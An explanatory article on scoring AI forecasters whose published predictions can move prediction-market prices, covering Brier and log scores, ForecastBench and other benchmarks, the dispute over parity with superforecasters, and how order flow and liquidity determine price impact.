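# Scoring AI forecasters whose published predictions move market prices

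## How probability forecasts are scored, and what publication can disturb

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a possible event, such as 0.7 for a central bank cutting interest rates at its next meeting. Weather offices have published such numbers for decades. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did much to establish the practice of checking them in politics and economics. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how Tetlock collected testable predictions from experts, waited to see which came true, and found that the experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later described a small group who did much better, and called them superforecasters.

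An AI forecaster is usually a general language model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, inside a program that takes it through a long research process. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It returned 7%, with 212 sources, after a five-minute run that cost eight dollars. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put the chance at 5 to 10%.

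The agreement is striking, but nobody will know the answer until 2040, and even then a single outcome will not settle whether 7% was a good forecast. Judging a forecaster requires many forecasts, a rule for scoring them, and usually someone else's forecasts on the same questions for comparison. For AI systems, the comparison forecasts often come from a market, which is a problem because traders can read an AI's published forecast and act on it.

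### Why a price can stand for a probability

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts on events. On Kalshi and Polymarket, two large prediction markets, a typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose the contract on a rate cut costs 60 cents. A trader who thinks the chance of a cut is 70% expects to get back 70 cents on average, and so buys, while one who thinks it is 50% expects to gain by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until no trader with money available expects enough gain to make another trade worthwhile. People therefore read a price of 60 cents as a probability of 60%.

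Traders can profit from knowing something others don't, so the market price pools scattered information. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gives this as one reason researchers use market prices as benchmarks for language models. It also cites Manski (2006) for the caveat that when traders disagree, the price need not be a simple summary of their beliefs.

A market price can be far from the traders' average belief. Suppose 100 traders have a dollar each and spend all of it on whichever side looks cheap to them. Sixty of them think the event has a 65% chance, and forty think it has a 5% chance. At a price of 60 cents, the first group's $60 buys 100 contracts that pay if the event happens. The other group's $40 buys 100 contracts that pay if it does not, at 40 cents each. The two sides match, so the market settles at 60 cents, although the average belief is 41%. Fees also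 affect the price, as does the cost of tying up money for a year in a contract that settles next December. A market price is often a very good forecast, but it has errors of its own.

Let q be the event's true probability, which nobody observes, and let p be the published forecast. Let m0 be the market price just before publication and m1 the price after traders have reacted.

### The Brier loss, the log score and honesty

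Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier loss, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is (p − y)², the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets a loss of 0.25 every time.

The event happens with probability q, so the expected loss of a forecast p is

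q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Both sides multiply out to q − 2pq + p². The first term on the right-hand side, q(1 − q), is the uncertainty of the event itself, which no forecaster can change if q is fixed. The second term is the penalty for missing q, and it is zero only when p equals q. If q is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, while forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 each have an expected loss of 0.25.

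A forecaster does not know q but has a belief about it. The same algebra applies with that belief in place of q, so the forecaster expects the lowest loss from reporting exactly that belief. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, or strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss.

Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. One example is the unsquared distance between p and y. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42 if they report 0.7, but 0.30 if they report 1.0. A forecaster paid according to this rule would do best to round every probability to 0 or 1.

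The other standard proper rule is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, derive it and the Brier score from one general formula, using different convex functions. With the sign flipped, so that lower is again better, the expected penalty for reporting p instead of q is

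q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which again is zero only at p = q. The practical difference lies at the extremes. Suppose the event fails to happen. Moving the forecast from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the Brier loss from 0.90 to 0.98, hardly at all, but raises the log loss from 3.0 to 4.6. A forecast of 1.0 for an event that fails has an infinite log loss. One piece of foolish certainty can sink a whole record under the log score, whereas under the Brier loss it costs at most 1.

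A Brier loss is hard to interpret without a baseline. Li and colleagues gave six language models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, with no search tools or information beyond the question itself. On the questions that resolved after the cutoff date, four Claude models from 2025 had average Brier losses between 0.183 and 0.192. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Giving every question the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216, because the outcomes were split roughly 32 to 68, so the models improved on that baseline by only 0.024 to 0.033. Systems that can search the web may well do better, and the study did not compare the models with Polymarket's prices.

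Comparison with a price follows the same logic. If m is the benchmark price, the forecaster's expected edge over it is

(m − q)² − (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) cancels because the forecaster and the market are scored on the same event. The edge is therefore a cleaner measure than the raw loss, as long as publishing p changes neither m nor q.

The condition for q appears in a 1956 paper by McCarthy, quoted by Boeken and colleagues: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever requests and pays for the forecast. Most work on scoring rules makes the same assumption, which is reasonable for rain but needs justification when thousands of investors or a health ministry will read the forecast.

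### Three things that publication can change

In the mildest case, publication moves only the benchmark. Suppose a company publishes a forecast of 0.70 for a rate cut while the contract trades at 0.60. Traders buy in response, and by evening the price is 0.68. The forecast does not influence the central bank's committee, so the probability of a cut, q, is unchanged; say it is 0.70. The forecaster's edge is 0.01 measured against the earlier price, m0, but only 0.0004 measured against the later price, m1. The forecast is as accurate as before, and its Brier loss against the outcome is still valid. Harford reports that AI systems do no better and no worse than the market at forecasting interest-rate decisions. That result reflects much better on the AI if the market had already absorbed its forecasts than if it had not.

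In other questions the price is the thing to be forecast. Suppose the question is whether a share now trading at $98 will close above $100 on Friday. A widely followed model puts the chance at 0.8, its followers buy, and the share closes at $101. The forecaster's Brier loss is 0.04. If nobody had read the forecast and the share had stayed at $98, the loss would have been 0.64. The same problem arises more slowly with house prices, when buyer and seller have both looked up a published estimate before they negotiate. An evaluator who worries about a contaminated benchmark can use the outcome instead, but here the outcome is itself a price that the forecast has moved.

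Published forecasts can also change events outside markets. A forecast of heavy traffic, for example, can lead drivers to take other roads. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic in which policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. Few infections then follow any forecast above one half and many follow any other forecast, so no forecast is correct. Such a problem is said to have no fixed point. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, and a forecaster may aim for this. Harford observes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and he finds it "not wholly reassuring" that systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies might produce very accurate forecasts.

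This last case is the most serious for scoring because, when q depends on p, the forecaster can change the term q(1 − q), which shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. A forecaster with some influence over the event can therefore lower its expected loss by making the event more predictable. A lower Brier loss can reflect either this influence or better knowledge, and the loss alone doesn't show which.

A single forecast can have several of these effects. A published election forecast, for example, may move the betting price within minutes and change turnout over the following weeks. Taking the benchmark price from before publication keeps the forecast from affecting the benchmark, but does not correct for its effect on turnout.

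### Where AI forecasters stood in late 2026

These effects matter only if people have reason to act on AI forecasts, and until recently few did. Metaculus, a forecasting site where entrants compete for points rather than trade contracts, has repeatedly set a team of professional human forecasters against a team of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the results for the whole series. The humans led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026, and by 0.26 in summer 2026.

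Metaculus derives these points from the log score. On yes-or-no questions, a lead of 20 points means that the humans typically gave the true outcome a probability about 22% higher, in relative terms, than the bots did. A lead of 0.26 points means a relative difference of about a quarter of one percent. The summer difference had a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large most of the time. The result is a tie, though questions vary so much that either side could have a modest undetected advantage. When forecasters were ranked individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots trailed the humans by 12 points, so AI forecasters vary widely in quality.

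AI forecasters did slightly better in open competition. On August 20, 2026, a bot called laertes led the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and bots, with 661 points against 621 for the best human, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports these standings. De Neufville works with Preseen, which had come third in the cup's spring edition, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, citing the cup and a benchmark called ForecastBench. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had put AI systems level with superforecasters on that benchmark. The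 experts whom Alexander consulted thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as whether the stock market will crash if a particular party wins.

At a prediction-market conference in June 2026, the founder of one start-up told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander later identifies the company as Preseen. Another founder, from FutureSearch, reported beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one built so that its returns do not depend on the market going up. These are founders' claims about their own products, and founders with good results are the most likely to mention them at a conference. Alexander believes both founders, though he allows that the stock-market result could be luck.

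Even if the reported profits are accurate, they are weak evidence of how publishing a forecast affects prices. They suggest that some AI forecasts were better than the market prices at the time, and that the forecaster could trade before the price caught up. They don't measure how far publication alone moves a price. Measuring that requires the price just before and just after the forecast is published, and some way to rule out other news in between.

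Publishing AI forecasts is already routine. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which any trader can read, gives probabilities and written reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of human experts. The founders who told Alexander about their returns come from two of these three companies.

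## Which market price the forecaster is compared with

An evaluator who compares an AI forecaster with a market has to choose a date for the market price, and the choice can reverse the result. The forecaster's edge over a price m can be written as a product:

(m − q)² − (p − q)² = (p − m)(2q − p − m)

The edge is positive when the true probability q is closer to the forecast p than to the market price m. If the forecast is 0.70 and the price is 0.50, the edge is positive when q is above the midpoint of 0.60 and negative when q is below it.

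### One forecast, two prices

Suppose a contract trades at m0 = 0.50 when a company publishes a forecast of 0.70, and the true probability is 0.70. The forecaster's edge over the old price is 0.20², or 0.04. Traders respond by buying until the price has closed 80% of the gap, so the pass-through k is 0.8 and the new price m1 is 0.66. The edge over the new price is 0.04², or 0.0016. For any correct forecast, the edge shrinks to (1 − k)² of its original size, which here is one twenty-fifth.

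A smaller edge also takes far more questions to detect. On a single question, the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 2|p − m|√(q(1 − q)). If every question were like this one, the expected edge would be two standard errors above zero after 84 independent questions against the old price and after 2,100 against the new price.

Few forecasts are exactly right, and a small error can make the forecaster's edge over the new price negative. Suppose q is 0.65. The forecast of 0.70 is 5 points too high, but the old price of 0.50 was 15 points too low, so the forecaster has an edge of 0.02 over the old price. After publication the price is 0.66, only 1 point too high, and the forecaster's edge over it is −0.0024. The forecast moved the price much closer to q, but an evaluator who uses the new price will conclude that the forecaster is worse than the market. At k = 0.8, a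 forecast that overshoots q keeps a positive edge over the new price only if the overshoot is less than a tenth of the gap between the forecast and the old price.

Large errors, on the other hand, look smaller. Suppose q is 0.50, so the old price was right and the forecast of 0.70 is wrong. The forecast scores 0.04 worse than the old price but only 0.0144 worse than the new one, because traders who believed it moved the price towards it. An evaluator who checks only whether the price later moved towards the forecast will count this error as a success.

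All of this favours the old price, but an old price doesn't reflect any news that came out between its date and the forecast. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) deals with the reverse problem, in which the traders have the later news. It tests language models on questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, without giving them any news from after their training. Comparing them with the final price would be unfair, so the study uses the last price on or before each model's training cutoff. If nobody had bet by then, it uses the opening probability, which is set by the market's creator, defaults to 0.5, and is very easy to beat. For a published forecast, the fairest price is the last one before publication, provided the forecaster finished its research at about the same time.

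The gap between p and m can also close because the forecaster copies the price. Then p = m, and the forecaster's edge is zero whatever the truth is. If a forecast and a price agree closely at the end of a month, those two numbers alone don't show whether the traders followed the forecaster or the reverse.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, argue that many comparisons between models and markets are circular because models can copy the market's price. Benchmark builders often take their questions from prediction markets, so a model may have seen the price in its training data or may find it with a search. One example in the paper is a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it, and explaining their bets, since May 2023.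 Paleka and colleagues propose giving models the price and measuring only how much they improve on it. Human forecasters can also see the crowd's forecast and are expected to do better than it.

### ForecastBench and the copier line

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, comes close to that proposal. Every two weeks the institute issues 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which it generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are "market questions", which it takes from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain that entrants in the main "tournament" ranking receive the current market forecast with each market question. This "current" forecast is typically from ten days before entrants' forecasts are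 due, when the institute builds the question set.

The institute then scores entrants against a different price, the market price on the due date. Once the event resolves, it subtracts that price's Brier loss from the entrant's, so a negative score means the entrant did better than the due-date price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, measured how much the ten days matter. Over 3,175 resolved questions, the average Brier loss was 0.0767 for the due-date price and 0.0843 for the price shown to entrants.

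An entrant that repeats the price it was shown will therefore score 0.0076 worse than zero on average. Dominus calls the resulting leaderboard score the copier line. The leaderboard uses the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier loss). Always answering 50% earns 50, and perfect foresight earns 100. Before converting each adjusted score to this index, the institute adds back the market's average loss. In August 2026, repeating the shown price would have earned 70.93 points on market questions, and repeating the due-date price would have earned 72.26. The superforecasters had 75.6, and the best AI system, from Cassi AI, had 76.6. Of the 273 entries, 204 were at or below 70.93.

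Kučinskas and colleagues describe the index as strictly proper, but on a single question it reduces to the unsquared distance between p and y, which is not proper. The problem shrinks when the institute averages over hundreds of questions before taking the root. A bigger problem is that scores from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. Their edge over the market had not changed, but the newly resolved questions were harder, which raised the average market loss that the institute adds back.

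Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market, each set covering at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were worse than the market and none was better. These counts are Dominus's own calculations from the institute's public data. Bastani and colleagues confirm the ten-day lag and the adjustment by the market's loss.

The test compared entrants with the due-date price, because it used the adjusted score, which sets zero at that price. Dominus instead presents the result as a comparison with the price that entrants were shown. An entrant that only copied the shown price would score about +0.0076 and, given enough questions, would count among the 442 failures. Some of the 442 may therefore have done no worse than the price in their prompts.

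Whether the due-date price is too harsh a comparison depends on the entrant's tools. Dominus says nobody could reach the due-date line by copying, because no participant saw that price. But tournament entrants may use the web, and Bastani and colleagues point out that a model could improve on the supplied price by looking up the current one. The better baseline is therefore 72.26 for an entrant with a search tool and 70.93 for one without.

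Two forecasters came close to passing the test. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, with a 95% interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055, and the superforecasters' was −0.0173, with an interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016. Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out for its high rank, presumably on many of the same questions. Cassi probably does add some information to the price, but the evidence is weaker than its uncorrected p-value of 0.004 suggests.

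Most models get nearly all their forecasting skill from the market price they are shown. The institute runs its own models twice on identical questions, with and without the price in the prompt. According to Dominus, the typical index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. The models would have scored even higher by repeating the price. GPT-4.5 came close to doing so. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices it was shown, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. For a while it ranked first among models on market questions, ahead of newer systems.

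Traders' reactions to a round's forecasts can hardly affect this benchmark, because the institute takes the scoring price on the day the forecasts are due. Forecasts that an entrant published earlier could affect it. Suppose a company posts daily probabilities on its website for a question that later appears in ForecastBench. Traders may have moved the price towards those probabilities before the due date. With a pass-through of 0.8, a correct forecaster would lose 96% of its measured edge, and rivals that copy the price would benefit from the company's research.

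### The dispute over parity

In its July 2026 parity report, the Forecasting Research Institute also named Cassi as the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions. The parity claim rests on a test of whether each system was as accurate overall as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The test therefore did not detect a difference in accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the forecasters are equal. The institute acknowledged the overlapping intervals and called the results "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance".

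Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared about a week later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are good. The human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. It also objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions.

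The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and Cassi answered different ones in 2026, so on market questions they can be compared only through the market price. The superforecasters had an average Brier loss of 0.0830 on their 57 resolved questions, against 0.1003 for the due-date price. Comparing their edge over the price with Cassi's assumes that the markets were equally accurate in both years. If traders had begun to use AI forecasts by 2026, Cassi faced a harder benchmark than the humans did, and the comparison understates Cassi's skill. Nobody has measured this effect. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would largely remove the problem by having people and machines answer the same questions.

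Good Judgment's other main objection is that the July report did not mention copying, even though the institute had documented GPT-4.5's behaviour. Good Judgment points to a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system tied with the market. In its explanation for one meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Copying the market would produce the same tie, so the result is poor evidence of independent skill.

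Good Judgment also says that superforecasters beat both the market and the AI before the September 2025 rate cut, because they kept their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. But this is only one meeting, and anyone who habitually rounds likely events up to certainty would also have beaten both.

### What a forecaster adds when it has the price

The clearest experiment on this point comes from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater. It describes a system in which several AI agents search the news independently, a supervising agent looks into their disagreements, and a final statistical step pushes cautious probabilities towards 0 or 1. The team tested forecasters on 76 ForecastBench market questions, varying whether the forecasters could search and whether they saw the market price.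 When the team withheld the price, it also blocked the largest prediction-market sites.

| Forecaster | Has the market price? | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no search | No | 0.116 |
| Language model, no search | Yes | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | – | 0.096 |
| AIA Forecaster, with search | No | 0.085 |
| AIA Forecaster, with search | Yes | 0.075 |

The system's headline loss was 0.075, against 0.096 for the market. Without the price, its loss was 0.085, so it had about half of that advantage before it was given the price. The other half came from combining the price with its own research. The model without search also improved when it was given the price, but it would have scored better by simply repeating the price. As Alur and colleagues also warn, an evaluator who saw only the two results with prices would learn much less about how well each system could forecast a question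 that has no market.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. The sample has only 76 questions, and the benchmark is the price that ForecastBench put in its prompts, which is typically ten days older than the due date. If the system's searches ran up to the due date, some of its advantage comes from later news. Bridgewater ran the test in 2025 on questions from July 2024, so traders could not have reacted to the forecasts. The delay did allow later articles to leak information into the searches, but Alur and colleagues estimate that only 1.65% of search results contained leaks. In their worst-case check on the full question set, the leaks changed the Brier loss by less than 1%.

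The market price beat AIA Forecaster on a harder set of 1,610 questions, with a loss of 0.111 against 0.126. The questions came from 322 actively traded markets on politics, economics and technology, each forecast at five dates. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, had a lower loss than either, at 0.106, so a forecaster with a negative edge can still add information that the market price lacks.

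The team also ran a live test in August 2025. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system's loss was 0.100 and the market's was 0.111, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few markets. Bridgewater's report came out in November, so its readers could not have moved those prices.

Another 1,750 markets were still open, so the team had no outcomes for them and instead measured the squared distance between forecast and price. This distance was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without, which they took as a sign that search helps. That inference is reasonable when the forecaster cannot see the price and traders cannot see the forecast, but the measure fails if either condition is missing. A forecaster that copied the price would score a perfect zero, and the score for the wrong forecast of 0.70 in the earlier example would improve from 0.04 to 0.0016 as the price rose towards 0.70.

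### Scoring by profit

Some evaluators ask instead whether a forecaster could make money. Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on Kalshi's markets, reports both kinds of measure. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) give every model the same news articles and the same snapshot of market prices when it forecasts. They then simulate a $1 bet on each market at those prices, on whichever side is cheaper relative to the model's forecast. If Yes costs 50 cents, a dollar buys two contracts, which return $2 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The Average Return is the mean payout per dollar, so 1 is break-even.

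Over 1,367 events, three-quarters of them in sport, GPT-5 had the best Brier loss of the models the paper highlights, at 0.184. The market price scored 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5's Average Return was 0.943, the highest of any model, meaning it lost nearly 6 cents on the dollar. Betting on the market's own probabilities returned 0.899.

Profit responds to a moving price differently from the Brier edge. If the forecast of 0.70 is correct, a dollar spent on Yes returns $1.40 on average at the old price of 0.50 but only $1.06 at the new price of 0.66, so the apparent advantage shrinks, as before. If q is really 0.50, the same bet breaks even on average at the old price and returns only 76 cents at the new one. Waiting for the new price therefore makes a bad forecast look better on the Brier edge but worse on profit, because the late buyer pays a price that traders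 have mistakenly raised.

The two measures can also disagree when the price does not move. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.60 and a price of 0.50. A forecast of 0.45 is closer to the true probability than a forecast of 0.90, but it leads to a losing bet on No, while the 0.90 forecast leads to a winning bet on Yes.

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, work out the general relation. Several of them also built Prophet Arena, and Kagan works at Kalshi's research arm. They show that every proper scoring rule has a matching betting rule, which makes money on average whenever the forecaster has an edge under that scoring rule and the market is liquid enough. For the Brier loss, the bettor buys contracts in proportion to the disagreement with the price. In the case of a single yes-or-no contract, buying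 2(p − m) of them has an expected profit, before costs, of

2(p − m)(q − m) = edge + (p − m)²

The overestimate of 0.90 makes money because of the extra term. Its edge is −0.08, but the squared disagreement adds 0.16, so the profit is 0.08.

The bettor must subtract from this the cost of moving the price by buying. If the bettor's purchases push the price up steadily from m0 to p, the average price paid is the midpoint, so the cost cancels the extra term and the profit is exactly the edge over the old price. In the main example, buying 0.4 contracts at an average of 0.60, when each is worth 0.70, yields a total profit of 0.04. Real exchanges also have fees and gaps between buying and selling prices. Gu and colleagues ran an AI agent with real money on Kalshi for a month and made a profit, which they present as a preliminary demonstration.

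Prophet Arena compares each forecast with the market price at the same moment, so that price can't reflect a reaction to the forecast. However, the models forecast each event repeatedly, each time halfway between the previous forecast and the market's close (for example, 16, 8 and then 4 days before it). If readers can see the first forecast while the market is open, the price compared with the second may already reflect the first.

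*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had six models trade autonomously on Kalshi with $10,000 each from 12 January to 9 March 2026, making a decision every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money. From 9 February they could also trade on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for opportunities. The average loss there was only 1.1%, although one model made no trades. The Kalshi result is narrow, because weather markets made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions. It also depends on bet sizing, fees and the difficulty of finding someone to trade with, as well as forecasting ability.

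In this design, a model buys at whatever price is on offer, and Zhang and colleagues value its open positions at the price for which it could sell them at once, so there is no single benchmark price. The project's website displays the models' performance in real time, and each order reaches the exchange as it is made. Zhang and colleagues consider the positions too small to move prices, but they also report that orders often failed because nobody was offering contracts at the desired price. This suggests that some of these markets were thin enough for a modest order to move the price.

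If other traders did follow a model, its results would look better than its forecasts were. Suppose a model buys at 0.50 and its followers push the price to 0.66. Its account then shows a gain of up to 16 cents a contract, even if the true probability is 0.50. Holding the contract until the event resolves would erase that gain on average, but selling early would lock it in. The models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early. Most of them lost money on average on those positions, so there is little sign of followers so far.

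## How a published forecast reaches the price

The earlier examples assumed a pass-through of 0.8. In a real market, k depends on who reads the forecast, how much they trust it and how much money they will stake on it.

In the earlier example, the contract trades at 0.50 and the forecast is 0.70. The forecast moves the price only if readers trade on it. A reader who had agreed with the market might now give the forecast 80% of the weight and the old price 20%. That reader would put the probability at 0.66 and buy at any price below 66 cents. If such readers have enough money, they push the price up to 0.66 and k is 0.8, but if their money runs out when the price is 0.58, k is 0.4. Afterwards the price may stay where it is, or traders who think the forecast is wrong may push it back.

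### Why orders move prices

The standard account of how orders become price changes is a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. One trader knows what an asset is worth. Other people buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. Market makers, who stand ready to trade with anyone, see only the net order flow, meaning total purchases minus total sales. They can't tell informed orders from uninformed ones, but heavy net buying is more likely when the asset is worth more than its price, so they raise the price in proportion:

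m1 − m0 = λ × net order flow

In the simplest version, with one round of trading, the sensitivity of the price to orders is λ = s/(2u), where s is the standard deviation of the asset's value, given what the market makers know, and u is the standard deviation of the uninformed orders. The price responds more to orders when the informed trader might know a great deal, and less when there is plenty of uninformed trading to hide that trader's orders.

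The informed trader knows that buying raises the price, and so stops before the price reaches the value they know. In equilibrium, their orders close half of the gap between the old price and that value on average, so k is 0.5. If N traders have the same information and trade independently, they compete for the profit and k rises to N/(N + 1), which is 0.8 for four traders and 0.99 for 99. On this reasoning, a forecast that many people read and believe should move the price further than the same forecast sold to one hedge fund.

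Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, describe how private information moved the price in a Kalshi market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, fraternity members bought No, and the Yes price fell from about 70 cents to 30. The market settled at No. Across 41.6 million Kalshi trades, Bartlett and O'Hara found that informed orders moved prices more in markets about one person or company than in markets about share indices or the economy. This fits Kyle's model, because one well-placed person can know much more about the Bezos family's plans than about next month's inflation.

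Unlike the stepson's remark, a published forecast is also available to market makers. A market maker who believes the forecast will raise an offer from 51 cents to 67 before anyone buys a contract, since otherwise readers will buy at the old price. The price then moves without any order flow. An estimate of λ alone therefore can't give the pass-through of a public forecast. It measures how much money readers need to move the price if the people on the other side of the trade have not changed their minds.

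### What it costs to move a price

Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, which are lists of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. A buyer takes the cheapest offers first and then pays more. The cost of moving the price depends on how many contracts are offered at each price and on whether traders withdraw their offers once the buying starts. A thin market may have hardly any offers.

An automated market maker solves that problem with a formula that always quotes a price. Manifold uses one. Polymarket also began with one but later switched to an order book. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the general reason for such a switch, which is that once enough traders arrive, they supply their own quotes and nobody needs to subsidise a formula.

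The best-known formula is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which has a liquidity parameter b. If traders have bought z more Yes contracts than No contracts, the Yes price, as given in *ParlayMarket* (2026), is

e^(z/b) / (1 + e^(z/b))

Adding up this price over every contract bought gives the total cost of raising it from m0 to m1:

b ln((1 − m0)/(1 − m1))

With b = 1,000, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.66 costs 1,000 × ln(0.50/0.34), or about $386. The buyer receives 663 contracts at an average of 58 cents. If the true probability is 0.70, the expected profit is $79. If it is 0.50, the expected loss is $54, so anyone can shift this price quite cheaply for reasons other than profit. Doubling b doubles the cost, the number of contracts, and the expected profit or loss. It also doubles the market sponsor's maximum loss, which is b ln 2, or $693 here, when the price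 starts at 0.50.

On an order book, researchers have to estimate the equivalent cost from data. The first part is the spread between the best buying and selling prices. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) found a median spread across 600 Polymarket markets of 4% of the price, or about two cents, for contracts near 50 cents, and 18% for contracts below 10 cents. *Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (2026) gives similar figures for Kalshi's economic markets, with spreads of two cents near the middle of the price range and five at the extremes. Kalshi also charges a fee, which is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026). A reader who pays the fee and half the spread therefore needs to disagree with a 50-cent price by nearly three cents before buying makes sense. For smaller disagreements, the pass-through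 from trading may be zero.

Larger orders also need more contracts than the best price offers. In Dubach's median market, only 14% of the contracts on offer across the ten best price levels were at the best price, and the rest were spread fairly evenly across the other nine. Yet *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* reports that only 16% of large political trades on Kalshi filled at more than one price level at once. Large traders probably limit or split their orders to avoid this.

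The broadest estimate of price impact comes from Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*. They regressed price changes on net dollar flow for 11,898 Polymarket contracts from 2024 and 2025, excluding periods of unusually concentrated trading, and found a clear positive slope for 43% of them. Within that group, the median flow associated with a five-point move was $21,773, ranging from $6,800 for culture markets to $110,183 for sports markets. A logarithmic market maker would need a liquidity parameter b of about 207,000 to be as expensive to move from 0.50 to 0.55. By extrapolation, the move from 0.50 to 0.66 would take $70,000 to $80,000.

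These dollar amounts are not the cost of moving a price, because news can cause both the buying and the price change, and a trader who does move a price by buying can sell the contracts later. The amounts are more useful for comparing markets. Ibrahim and Zaki found that a five-point move was associated with $5,171 in the least prominent fifth of markets and $56,927 in the most prominent fifth.

Many questions on which AI forecasts would be most useful have thin markets. A 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk, whose author runs FutureSearch, sorted the potentially informative markets on both exchanges by purpose. The median market on a risk such as a military strike or a bank failure had attracted $82,000 in trades over its life. For markets that help interpret the news, such as those on recessions, the median was $13,000 by the end of 2025. Even Kalshi's main series on Federal Reserve interest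 rates had a median daily volume of only $9,326, though its busiest day exceeded $651,000. One reader with a few thousand dollars could account for much of an ordinary day's trading in that series.

Depth also changes over a market's life. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, estimate that λ in the 2024 presidential election market fell from about 0.518 in the early months to 0.01 in October, so the same order moved the price about one-fiftieth as far. A forecast published in February could therefore have moved the price a long way with very little money behind it. To have the same effect in October, it would have needed a great deal of money or a very persuasive argument.

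Some published estimates of λ are unreliable. Estimating λ requires knowing whether the buyer or the seller initiated each trade. Dubach shows that trade directions inferred from Polymarket's public order-book feed are right only about 59% of the time. In one week, replacing the inferred directions with the true ones changed the sign of λ in 15 of 25 markets. Ibrahim and Zaki avoid this error by reading directions from the blockchain. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) also uses blockchain directions, but its signed estimates of λ are negative, whereas Kyle's model predicts positive ones. The positive medians it reports are medians of absolute values.

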